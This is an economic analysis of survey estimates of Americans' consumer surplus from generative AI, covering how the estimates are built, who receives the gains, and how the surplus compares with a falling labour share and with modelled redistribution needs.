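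The number of users comes from a separate survey by Bick and colleagues, which found that 56% of adults use generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that share to the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64, so the total leaves out older users, although some of them answered the survey. About 60 million Americans are 65 or over. If 19% of them use a chatbot, the share Pew found for ChatGPT, and value it as much as other users do, they would add about $17 billion.

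| Estimate | Users | Mean WTA, a month | Median WTA, a month | Yearly total from the mean | Yearly total from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82.3 million | $98 | $0.52 | $97 billion | $0.5 billion |
| July 2025 | 98.8 million | $98 | $3.39 | $116 billion | $4 billion |
| March 2026 | 115.3 million | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion | $16 billion |

The last column multiplies the median by the number of users and by 12, as the thirteen-country study of Facebook did. By that method, Americans' gain from all generative AI in March 2026 was about a ninth of the $137 billion that study estimated for Facebook in the United States.

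### What made the total grow

The first two estimates both use a mean of $98, so they differ only in the number of users. Collis dates the survey behind the $98 to the end of 2024. But the only survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report from that time had 502 respondents and a median of $0.52, while the median on Collis's curve is a little over $3, as it was in the July 2025 survey. So the $97 billion was probably calculated by multiplying a 2025 valuation by the number of users in 2024.

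Part of the growth in users also comes from a revised adoption rate. Collis used 40%, but later data from Bick and colleagues put the rate at 46% in November 2024. At that rate, the first total would have been $111 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of $112 billion, based on 95 million users.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress the next rise, from $116 billion to $172 billion. By their own method, about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase comes from higher valuations, $19.5 billion from new users and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. But two changes between the surveys exaggerate the increase.

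The team calculated the July 2025 total with an adoption rate of 48%, which Bick and colleagues had measured in February 2025. By August the rate was 55%, which would have raised the total to $133 billion. The March 2026 total also uses an older rate, from November 2025, but adoption was growing more slowly by then.

The highest offer also rose, from $400 in 2025 to $500 in 2026. Collis lists the offers behind the 2025 mean of $98 as $1, $3, $7, $20, $55, $150 and $400. About 56% of users refused $1, 28% refused $55 and 12% refused $400. If you join all seven points with straight lines, the area under the curve up to $400 is exactly $98. Extending the curve to $500 would add $10 to $17. With both corrections, the July 2025 total is roughly $150 billion, and the rise to March 2026 is between 10% and 17% instead of 48%.

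In the July 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that valuations per user fell slightly after March and that new users drove the growth. If the mean was no higher than $124.50 a month, a total of $183 billion a year implies at least 122 million users, or 59% of Americans aged 18 to 64. The mean may have fallen because late adopters value AI less than early ones, even if existing users value it as much as before. For example, if 8 million newcomers valued AI at $70 a month and everyone else still averaged $124.50, the mean would drop to $121.

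Bank forecasts look ambitious by comparison. HSBC's *The billions of AI consumer surplus* projects a surplus of $250 billion in 2027, or 0.8% of GDP, and calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. At a surplus of $124.50 per user per month, reaching that total would take 167 million users, about 81% of Americans aged 18 to 64.

### Why the top offer decides the total

The size of the total depends mostly on people who would refuse every offer in the survey. To see why, we need the slope of the curve (b in the Facebook equation), which Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't publish for AI. It can be worked out from their results, because only one slope gives both a median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50 with a $500 ceiling. That slope is about 0.41, and the share of users who would refuse p dollars is then

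1 / [1 + (p / 11.48)^0.41]

| Monthly offer | Share of users who refuse it on this curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 17.5% |

The curve is about as flat as Facebook's. Raising the offer from $100 to $500 persuades only another 12 people in every hundred to accept. With any slope below 1, the share who refuse falls so slowly that the mean grows without limit as the ceiling rises, so the total depends on the $500 ceiling.

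| Ceiling | Mean WTA, a month | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | about $280 billion |
| $5,000 | about $590 | over $800 billion |

All four totals come from the same answers and the same curve. Nobody in the survey saw an offer of $1,000, so we can't tell from the data whether $280 billion is closer to the truth than $172 billion.

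Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their ceiling conservative, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and may have wanted much more. That is fair for those respondents, but the fitted curve has 17.5% of users refusing $500. Around 270 people saw that offer, so chance could move the 12% by about four points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. A curve with the same median that passes through 12% at $500 gives a mean of about $99 and a total of $138 billion, a fifth less than the published total.

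A few careless or stubborn answers would also change the estimate a lot. Suppose 5% of respondents would refuse any offer, perhaps because they didn't believe anyone would pay them. The calculation counts each of them at $500, which adds $25 to the mean and about $35 billion to the total.

This survey can measure the median fairly well but can barely measure the mean, which is still the right statistic for a national total. Offering people several thousand dollars, with a real chance of payment, would improve the estimate of the mean much more than running another survey with the same seven offers.

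### A blogger's $25 billion

The blogger stevenc81 thinks the estimate is five to ten times too high and proposes about $25 billion in *What AI is actually worth*. One of his arguments is that only about 5.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay $20 a month for it, which seems impossible if users value AI at $124.50. But $124.50 is a mean, the typical user's figure is $11.48, and subscriptions show only what people will pay for the improvement over the free version.

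stevenc81 also says the survey ignores substitutes such as Google Search and Wikipedia. It doesn't. Respondents would have kept both, so anyone who could easily go back to them would have named a low price.

His better argument is that WTA is usually higher than willingness to pay (WTP), the measure we need to compare the gains from AI with lost wages. A 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell found that WTA was about seven times WTP on average. Dividing $124.50 by seven gives about $18 a month, or $25 billion a year. The right ratio for chatbots could be quite different, since the average covers many kinds of goods and the gap tends to be smaller for ordinary things sold in shops. But for the comparison with wages, $25 billion is a more sensible starting point than $172 billion.

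### Who the surplus goes to

In March 2026, 44% of Americans aged 18 to 64 did not use generative AI and so gained nothing from it directly. The gains are very uneven among users. On the fitted curve, 27% of users would give up AI for a month for $1. The 17.5% who would refuse $500 account for $88 of the mean monthly value of $124.50 per user, or 70% of the national surplus. The observed share who would refuse $500 is 12%, and with that figure they account for about 60%. Depending on which share is used, about 7% to 10% of working-age Americans receive most of the $172 billion.

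How often people use AI is the best predictor of how much they value it. In regressions by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median valuation rises about sixfold with each step from "rarely" to "occasionally" to "regularly." They report a gap of $36.90 a month between regular and infrequent users, which fits medians of roughly $38 for regular users and $1 for infrequent ones.

Men's median valuation is about 3.5 times that of women of similar age, income, education and background, and still more than twice as high after controlling for how much they use AI. By contrast, women valued Facebook more than men did. Older users value AI more than younger ones, but fewer older people use it.

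The results for income depend on which other factors the regression controls for. When the team controlled only for personal characteristics such as age, sex and education, users with higher incomes were less likely to accept an offer. The coefficient implies a valuation about 50% higher for each unit of income, though the paper doesn't define the unit. Once the team also controlled for how often people use AI, whether they use it for work and whether they have a paid plan, the difference fell to about 20% and could easily have been due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that income is only weakly associated with valuation.

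That conclusion is too narrow to show who gains. If income raises valuations by raising use, controlling for use removes the effect we want to measure. Suppose a lawyer values a chatbot highly because her desk job leads her to use it every day, while a cleaner, who has little use for one at work, opens it once a month. Controlling for use means comparing the lawyer with a cleaner who uses AI just as often. Those two value it about equally, but few such cleaners exist. The first regression is the better guide to who gains, although it also controls for education, which is another way in which income and AI use are connected.

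Even so, valuations seem to differ less than incomes do, so poorer users may well gain more relative to their income, as they seem to from Facebook.

Card payments are a useful check because they record what people do. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, searched American credit and debit card records for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of them. Those earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, explains that the researchers kept only months with at least 20 transactions, to make it likely that they were seeing a person's main card. This cut the sample from 174 million consumers to 82 million, and it probably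 underrepresents people who rarely pay by card, many of whom are poor.

It is less clear whether the income gap is closing. In America, the gap between the highest and lowest income groups in the share of households paying for AI grew from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in the year to early 2026, according to Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*. By then, about 5% of households on $150,000 or more were paying. In Britain, University of Warwick's *UK’s AI subscription surge* reports that early subscribers earned 70% more than the average worker and recent ones only 30% more. The top fifth of British earners are still almost twice as likely to subscribe as the bottom fifth. The difference between occupations is larger, with 16% of people in office-based roles subscribing compared with 2.5% of nurses and midwives. The American gap may have widened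 only because subscriptions are spreading fast, so the same process may be happening in both countries.

### What respondents had in mind

The offers were hypothetical. For Facebook, people asked for about a third as much when the offer was hypothetical as when it was real, and Collis puts the ratio at 3.5. If that ratio applied to AI, the $172 billion would be far too low. A correction for willingness to pay would bring the figure back down, but nobody has tested either correction on chatbots. Respondents also imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it, so their answers include any fear of falling behind.

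A smaller problem is that the paper words the question inconsistently. In the body, Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote it as asking about "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in the appendix has "any AI tool". Someone who uses ChatGPT and Gemini could take "any" to mean that she would lose only one of them, and so accept a small sum. Respondents had used 2.6 AI products on average, so this reading would lower many people's valuations. If some respondents read it that way, the true figure for all AI tools is higher than $124.50.

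The panel probably pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. People who answer surveys for money on Prolific spend a lot of time online and may use AI more than the average user. About a quarter of the respondents had a paid subscription, including those their employers pay for. If the same share of all 115 million users had one, that would be 29 million Americans, or 14% of those aged 18 to 64, compared with 2.9% in the card records. Employers' subscriptions and payments through app stores explain some of the difference, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

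The team also matched the sample's age, sex and ethnicity to the adult population, although only AI users, who tend to be younger, could take part. As a result, 36.5% of respondents were 55 or over. The respondents paid attention, though. Nobody claimed to have used a made-up AI product on the list, and 99.7% passed a question that told them which answer to select.

Multiplying a month's value by 12 to get a year's is also a guess. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people might lose more value from a year without AI than from 12 separate months without it, since a task they can put off for a few weeks eventually becomes urgent. The Facebook experiments suggest the opposite, because people who had spent four weeks off Facebook wanted somewhat less money to stay off it.

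### The part of the surplus that comes from work

Among respondents, 48.6% used AI for their jobs, and their median valuation was about 2.2 times that of similar people who didn't. Their answers therefore include money or time they gain at work, and whether this counts as an additional gain depends on where it ends up.

If the gain is extra pay, as for a freelance translator, the national accounts already include it. An office worker on a fixed salary may earn nothing extra. If he writes his reports faster and his employer gives him more of them, the gain goes to the firm's profits or its customers, and he has little reason to ask for money to give up the chatbot unless he fears falling behind his colleagues. If he finishes early and relaxes, the gain is his, but the accounts omit it. This case may be common, as it was among the Korean workers whom Suh and Oh surveyed.

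Time saved is an incomplete measure of that gain, however, because workers also care about which tasks they do, as Suh and Oh point out. If AI takes over the parts of a job that people enjoy, such as drafting or design, and leaves them with checking and form-filling, they can save time and still be little better off.

On the fitted curve, dividing a user's median valuation by 2.2 lowers the mean by about a fifth. Removing this work effect for half of all users would cut the total by roughly $20 billion, or more if their jobs are also the reason they use AI so often. The $20 billion is an estimate of how much of the total depends on work. It is not a measure of double counting, because some of it is leisure that economists should count. Separating the leisure from the double counting would require asking people how much they would accept to give up AI only outside work.

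### Do users keep most of the gain?

Collis calculates that consumers received about 93% of the welfare gains from generative AI in 2024. The calculation divides $97 billion of consumer surplus by the total of that surplus and about $7 billion of American revenue. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes the op-ed, which gives the revenue figure as the combined generative AI sales of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

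For the later estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. They take that number from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner, which covers worldwide spending on generative AI models rather than consumer revenue.

Company revenue gives a better figure for consumer spending. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year in early 2026 and Anthropic's at $19 billion. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and 20% of Anthropic's. Those shares imply that consumers worldwide paid the two companies about $19 billion a year, and American consumers paid only part of it.

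| Yearly surplus of American users | Users' share if all $19 billion came from them |
|---|---|
| $172 billion ($500 ceiling) | 90% |
| $90 billion ($200 ceiling) | 83% |
| $25 billion (WTA divided by seven) | 57% |
| $16 billion (median) | 46% |

Americans paid these two companies less than $19 billion, so users' true share is higher in every row, though counting payments to Google and others would reduce it a little. Users therefore probably receive more than half of what AI companies and consumers gain from each other. The claim that they receive over 90% depends on the $500 ceiling.

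Brynjolfsson and colleagues see their result as consistent with Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that innovators keep a small share of the gains. NBER's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, gives that share as 2.2% for the American nonfarm business sector since the Second World War. Nordhaus estimated that an innovator captures about 7% of the gain at first and that this share shrinks as rivals catch up. If an invention saves customers $100 a year, the inventor might keep $7 in the first year, less in the second and eventually almost nothing, while the customers go on saving.

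Nordhaus measured profits from innovation, while the AI figures compare surplus with revenue, which must cover computers, electricity and staff before there is any profit. OpenAI alone spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, more than the $15 billion a year that its consumers were paying in early 2026. Some of that computing served businesses or went into research, but the comparison suggests that AI companies' profits from consumers are small or negative.

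When a company provides AI below cost, its users can gain more than society as a whole does. Suppose a free chatbot is worth $30 a month to a student and costs the company $15 to run for her. She gains $30, the company loses $15, and society gains $15. Half of her surplus is a transfer from the company's investors. Adding up consumer surpluses without subtracting the cost therefore overstates what AI has added to the economy, and it treats the subsidy as a lasting benefit even though it may end.

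Nordhaus's average also covers decades of very different innovations, so it can't predict how much of the gains AI companies will keep. He was sceptical of investors who expected companies to keep more. According to the NBER, he calculated that internet-era firms would have had to capture about 90% of the gains from their innovations to justify the rise in their share prices between 1995 and 2000. Current AI investors may be making the same mistake, but they could be right if one company gets far ahead of its rivals.

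### Who pays for the free version

Competition is the main reason to expect users to keep a large share of the gains. Egan and colleagues find that only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the company, are still subscribed a year later, and that people switch most when a new model comes out. In their model of demand, people differ a lot in how much they want AI but care little about which company's AI they use. The researchers conclude that AI companies will have little power to raise prices unless one company pulls well ahead in quality, which had not happened by the spring of 2026. One of the researchers, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant to Fiserv, which supplied the card data.

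Prices so far are consistent with this. Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes the economist Jason Furman as saying that the standard subscription has stayed at $20 a month for three years while it and the free versions have improved enormously. Google cut the price of its most expensive plan from $250 to $200 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers*.

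But competition only pushes prices down towards costs, and a free chatbot is priced below its cost. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) quotes Yumei Dou of the investment firm InAI Capital, who says that rivalry limits what companies can charge while each customer uses more and more. Investors can cover the difference for years, but not indefinitely. When they stop, companies could make the free version worse, charge for it or show advertisements.

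The fitted curve gives a rough idea of what charging would do. If every company ended its free version and charged $20 a month, and if people would pay what they say they would accept, 56% of users, or 64 million people, would stop using AI. Yet the total surplus would fall by only $15 billion, or 9%, because those people account for so little of it. The companies would collect about $12 billion of the $15 billion. WTP is usually lower than WTA, so in reality even more people would leave. Because the national total changes so little when so many people leave, it is a poor guide to who benefits from free AI.

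OpenAI has chosen advertising for now. It launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and let users avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). That is a small fraction of OpenAI's spending on computing, so advertising would have to grow many times over to pay for the free version.

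Ji and colleagues also built a model of a company that sells subscriptions and shows ads. In the model, ads make answers less useful, for instance by favouring a sponsored product, but they also pay for better service. They can fund a useful chatbot for people who would get nothing if the company relied on subscriptions alone. Paying users are worse off, because the company makes the cheaper plans less attractive so that it can charge more for the plan without ads. Total consumer surplus is largest under a moderate limit on advertising, since a ban removes the money for free service and unlimited ads make that service less useful.

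The model assumes a monopoly, so it probably overstates how much subscribers would lose in a market where they can switch as easily as Egan and colleagues describe. Its prediction for the free version is more plausible, because users who pay nothing have to be worth something to advertisers or investors, whichever chatbot they choose.

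## Setting the AI surplus against a falling labour share

Americans' gains from using chatbots are worth between about $16 billion and $183 billion a year, depending on how economists calculate them. The share of income that goes to workers has fallen to a record low. In 2026 several prominent American economists disagreed about whether AI benefits ordinary people, partly because they were counting different benefits.

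### Krugman, Smith and DeLong

In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026), the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman calls AI "a technology of, by and for oligarchs" that does almost nothing for regular Americans. He bases this mainly on jobs. Data centres employ few people, and employment in the official category that includes them has fallen since ChatGPT's release. Building them creates fewer jobs than one would expect from the spending, because about two thirds of the cost of a large AI campus goes on computing equipment, most of it imported. Business construction has been flat under President Trump despite the AI boom. Krugman also blames the boom for much of the rise in interest rates.

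Noah Smith, an economist and Noahpinion blogger, replied that Krugman had underrated the construction jobs and ignored the fiscal, macroeconomic and consumer benefits. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) looks at employment rather than spending. Construction employment has risen since late 2022, even though the government has been deporting undocumented workers, who make up 13% of the industry's workforce. The trades that data centres need have gained the most jobs, and construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022.

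Electricians can be in great demand even when the construction industry as a whole is no busier. If total business construction is flat while companies build more data centres, they must be building less of something else.

Smith recalls Krugman's 1998 forecast that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. He cites Dolfen and colleagues, who found large consumer gains from online shopping, and Barrero, Bloom and Davis, who found large household gains from good internet access. These studies give reason to expect gains from AI, but they can't show how large those gains have been so far. Smith accepts that nobody knows how AI will affect income distribution in the long run.

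Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the macroeconomic benefit. Building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because imported equipment doesn't add to GDP. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The extra output is worth about $190 billion a year, close to the highest estimate of the AI surplus, and workers receive only part of it.

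These gains could also disappear. Furman finds that GDP would lose roughly as much if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares vanished. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share values would cut consumer spending by about $200 billion.

Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, expects AI's gains to go mostly to users and to be largely missing from GDP. In *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, he republished an argument by Davies about Google's plan to turn its search engine into an AI assistant. Davies finds such a tool useful but wouldn't pay for it, and Google would lose users at once if it charged. Google can't easily raise advertising prices either, because it already charges advertisers as much as a monopoly can. If people spend more time on Google, they see fewer advertisements elsewhere.

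Google may still invest heavily to protect its existing profits. In Davies's example, a company that earns profits of 100 will pay for a large investment if its profits would fall to 90 with the investment and to 50 without it. That spending could give users a better product while adding little to measured output. DeLong adds that advertising is an input to other companies' sales rather than a final product, and that users lose part of their gain if advertisements lead them to buy things they later regret.

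Egan and colleagues' evidence on competition supports DeLong's view that consumers will keep much of the gain. His argument applies less well to businesses, which were already paying Anthropic about $15 billion a year in early 2026. If AI makes businesses more productive, their extra output does count in GDP.

In *Paul Krugman, Cui Bono from the Coming of the Bio-Info Tech-Attention Economy*, DeLong also explains how gains can reach users without raising the wages of the people who produce them. He separates the product wage (pay measured in the goods a worker makes) from the user wage (pay measured in the goods she buys). Suppose a programmer earns $3,000 a month and makes software that sells for $100 a copy. If the price drops to $50 and her pay stays the same, her product wage doubles from 30 copies a month to 60. But if software is only 2% of what she buys, her user wage rises about 1%.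 Everyone else who buys software gains in the same way.

Krugman had himself made a similar argument in a debate about Europe. Output per hour is now about the same in the Netherlands as in the United States, although measured American productivity has grown much faster. If the whole difference had gone to Americans, the Dutch would have been about 25% ahead a generation ago, which they weren't. Krugman and DeLong conclude that much of the benefit of American technology reached the Dutch through lower prices. By the same reasoning, AI could help ordinary Americans without creating jobs for them. DeLong makes an exception for profits, which he agrees have risen more in the United States.

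The Stanford survey supports Krugman about the typical person and Smith about the total. The median user gains only $11.48 a month, and 44% of working-age Americans don't use AI, so most of the large total comes from a minority.

### What one point of labour share is worth

Gross domestic income is $32.2 trillion a year, so one percentage point of labour share is $322 billion. At face value, the July 2026 surplus of $183 billion from Brynjolfsson and colleagues equals 0.57 points. Dividing willingness to accept (WTA) by seven to approximate willingness to pay (WTP) gives a surplus of about $25 billion, or 0.08 points.

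The official labour share fell by 2.6 points between the start of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. That series covers about three quarters of the economy, so the fall amounts to roughly $630 billion a year. The comparable gain is the increase in the AI surplus since 2024, because people were already using chatbots before 2025. The published estimate of the surplus rose from $97 billion in 2024 to $183 billion, an increase of $86 billion, or about 14% of the loss.

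If total income stays the same and everyone's pay falls in proportion, a fall in the labour share from 50% to 49% cuts each worker's pay by 2%. On a $60,000 salary, that is $1,200 a year.

| Worker on $60,000 | Yearly value of AI to her | Part of the $1,200 it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use AI | $0 | none |
| Median user, WTA divided by seven | $20 | 2% |
| Median user | $138 | 11% |
| Mean, WTA divided by seven | $213 | 18% |
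| Mean | $1,494 | 125% |

Few people gain enough from AI to offset the loss, although the mean gain exceeds it. To come out ahead, a worker on $60,000 must value AI at more than $100 a month. On the curve fitted to the March survey, 29% of users value it that highly. Since 56% of working-age adults use AI, only about one in six working-age adults would come out ahead, even if users' WTA answers are the right measure.

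The mean user's gain would offset a fall of more than one point in the labour share, whereas the national surplus would offset a fall of only 0.57 points. The national figure is lower because there are fewer users than workers and because average pay with benefits is well above $60,000. One point of labour share is about $1,900 for each employed American.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

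These sums assume that AI moves income from workers to owners without making the economy larger. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled what happens when AI also makes the economy larger. They wrote the paper for The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. They describe three scenarios for 2030, which they stress are not predictions.

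The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks that either people or capital can perform. AI can help a worker do a task or take it over. When it takes over a task, the income from that task goes to the owners of capital, unless new tasks for people appear. How far the labour share falls in the model therefore depends largely on four assumptions.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
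|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that use where AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
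| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the assumptions together gives a good approximation of the fall in the labour share:

fall in points ≈ 60 × (work AI can affect) × (use) × (replacement) × (1 − new tasks)

For the modest scenario, this gives 60 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 points, the same as the full model. It gives 4.1 points for the substantial scenario, compared with 3.9 in the full model, and 16.2 for the extreme scenario, compared with 14.8.

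In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by a third but labour's share of income falls to three quarters of its former level, so workers' total income hardly changes. All of the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

Pay also shifts substantially between workers, which total labour income doesn't show. Korinek and colleagues separate "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, from all others. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. There are also about a fifth fewer of these jobs than in mid-2026, so their total pay is 31% lower. Wages in other occupations are about 34% higher, because a larger economy needs more electricians and builders, and AI doesn't do their work in this model.

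The result that labour income stays about the same depends on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres and machines. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it. Korinek and colleagues had no measurement of how easily capital can be added, so they chose a middle value and tested others. In the extreme scenario with scarcer capital, GDP is only 21.3% higher and the labour share is 41.2%, so total labour income is about 17% lower than without AI. It is about 17% higher if the supply of capital is unlimited at its usual return. Economists generally expect capital to adjust in the long run, but five years may not be long enough.

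The public expects a milder outcome than the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they thought AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median projected labour share for 2030 was 57.2%.

### How large the surplus would have to be without growth

Extra output does nearly all of the offsetting in these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues give no value to AI's use at home, so consumer surplus plays no part in their figures and would be an additional gain. We can work out how much of it workers would need if the growth didn't arrive. Write g for the extra GDP compared with a world without AI, and s for the new labour share. The surplus needed to make up for lost labour income, as a share of GDP without AI, is

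needed surplus = 60% − s × (1 + g)

The table applies this to a labour share of 45.2%, using the size of today's economy.

| Extra GDP from AI | Surplus needed per year | Multiple of $183 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 32.4% | close to zero | – |
| 24.3% | $1.2 trillion | 7 |
| 16.2% | $2.4 trillion | 13 |
| 8.1% | $3.6 trillion | 20 |
| None | $4.8 trillion | 26 |

Without growth, even if all 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 used AI, they would have to value it at more than $1,900 a month on average to replace the lost labour income, compared with $124.50 in March 2026. Surplus from free chatbots can't realistically reach that level.

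The table is only illustrative, because the automation that lowers the labour share also raises output, though perhaps not by much. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers but are only slightly better at the work. Korinek and colleagues describe such a case, combining the productivity gains of their substantial scenario with scarce capital, slow re-employment and no new tasks. In that case GDP is 7.2% higher, but labour income is lower by 4.3% of GDP, which is about $1.4 trillion at today's GDP and more than seven times the face value of the surplus.

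The surplus matters most if AI changes the economy very little. In the modest scenario, workers' total income is 0.6% higher, or about $116 billion a year at the economy's current size. The current surplus, taken at face value, is larger than that. Even the lower estimate of $25 billion adds about a fifth to workers' gain.

### Tabarrok's estimates of the transfers needed

The government could also make up for lost labour income with money. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, estimated how much money it would need to transfer to workers after ten years of AI. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, assumed that GDP per person would grow by 2% a year without AI and that workers would receive 60% of it. If G is the size of the economy relative to that path, then

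transfer as a share of GDP = 60% / G − s

If growth rises to 5% a year, the economy is 34% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and the labour share can fall to about 45% without reducing total labour income. If growth rises to 10%, the share can fall to 28%.

| View of AI | Yearly growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, following Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
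| Optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | none |
| Techno-optimist, following Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

The pessimist's case needs a transfer because the labour share falls slightly while the economy barely grows. At today's GDP, a transfer of 2.7% would be about $870 billion a year. The AI surplus, taken at face value, would cover about a fifth of that, and the $25 billion estimate would cover about 3%.

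In the techno-optimist's scenario, the labour share is less than half of today's, yet the transfer is only about twice the pessimist's as a share of GDP. Tabarrok concludes that compensation is quite affordable if growth is fast. He acknowledges that his totals don't show how much individual workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income in their extreme scenario would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They say no country has ever made transfers of that size in response to technological change.

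Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, replies that this overstates how hard the adjustment is. Over ten years, many accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses instead, so the economy can move away from accounting without every accountant having to change jobs. He also suggests cutting taxes on work and raising taxes on consumption. If workers do 45% of all consumption, each dollar shifted saves them a dollar in tax on work and costs them 45 cents in consumption tax. A shift worth 5% of GDP would therefore give them a net gain of 2.75% of GDP.

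The tax shift gets harder as the labour share falls. Federal payroll taxes now raise about 6% of GDP. At the same rates and a labour share of 45%, they would raise about 4.5%, so even abolishing them would not achieve a 5% shift. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that shrinking taxable pay could reduce government revenue just when the need for redistribution is greatest. A payroll tax cut also does not help people without jobs, so Tabarrok agrees that unemployed workers would need payments.

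He gives two precedents for large payments. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slave owners about 5% of GDP after abolition. Both show that governments can fund payments this large. But Britain compensated the owners, not the people they had enslaved, so the second precedent is little evidence that money reaches people with less political influence. Korinek and colleagues point to the American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports, which mostly received no compensation.

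*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* explains why growth alone isn't enough to leave everyone better off. In an ideal economy, people could insure themselves against a new technology before anyone knew who would lose from it, and everyone would share in the gains. Nobody can buy such insurance, so some redistribution is generally needed.

### Why surplus doesn't replace income

If a woman loses $100 of pay a month and gains a chatbot worth $100 a month to her, she is no worse off, provided she can spend less on other things. But she can't pay rent with the chatbot's value, so if she has only $60 left each month after rent, food and debts, she can't absorb the cut.

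Her WTP already reflects this, since she can't pay more than $60 for the chatbot, but her WTA doesn't. The objection that surplus can't pay the rent is therefore strongest against estimates based on WTA, which include all the national estimates for AI.

Some surplus turns into money. If a free chatbot replaces a tax adviser who charged $200, its user has $200 more for rent. Someone who uses it to write birthday poems may value it just as much but saves no money. The surveys don't distinguish between these two cases.

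Losses also fall on particular people. If 100 workers each earn $60,000, a one-point fall in the labour share from 50% costs them $120,000 in total, which could mean that two lose their jobs and the other 98 lose nothing. If all 100 gain the mean value of AI, their surplus totals $149,400, more than the loss, but the two without jobs are each still about $58,500 a year worse off, before any benefits.

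Korinek and colleagues cite research that displaced workers take pay cuts of 10% to 20% when they find new jobs, mostly if they change occupation. On a $60,000 salary, that is $6,000 to $12,000 a year, or 43 to 87 times what the median user gains from AI. Their model leaves out this loss because workers who change occupation earn the same as everyone else in the new one from the start.

Cheap AI may also replace the services that workers sell, as it did when the language student swapped $100 of lessons a month for a free chatbot. If her former teacher finds other work that pays $70 for the same hours, together they gain $70 a month. If the teacher finds no other work, the student's gain only offsets the teacher's loss, apart from any value the teacher puts on the extra free time.

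The damage could even raise the student's valuation. While lessons cost $100 a month, she would accept about that much to give up the chatbot, because she could go back to her teacher. If many teachers leave the profession and lessons rise to $160, she might ask for $160. A survey would then show an extra $60 of surplus, although nobody has gained anything.

Falling pay also lowers the value people place on AI. If a service is worth a fixed share of someone's income, a 20% pay cut also reduces their surplus from it by 20%, leaving less to offset the lost pay. People who lose their jobs may lose even more of the surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use AI for work value it more than twice as highly as similar users who don't. That extra value largely disappears with the job, though some people will find AI useful in looking for a new one.

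### How much of the fall AI has caused

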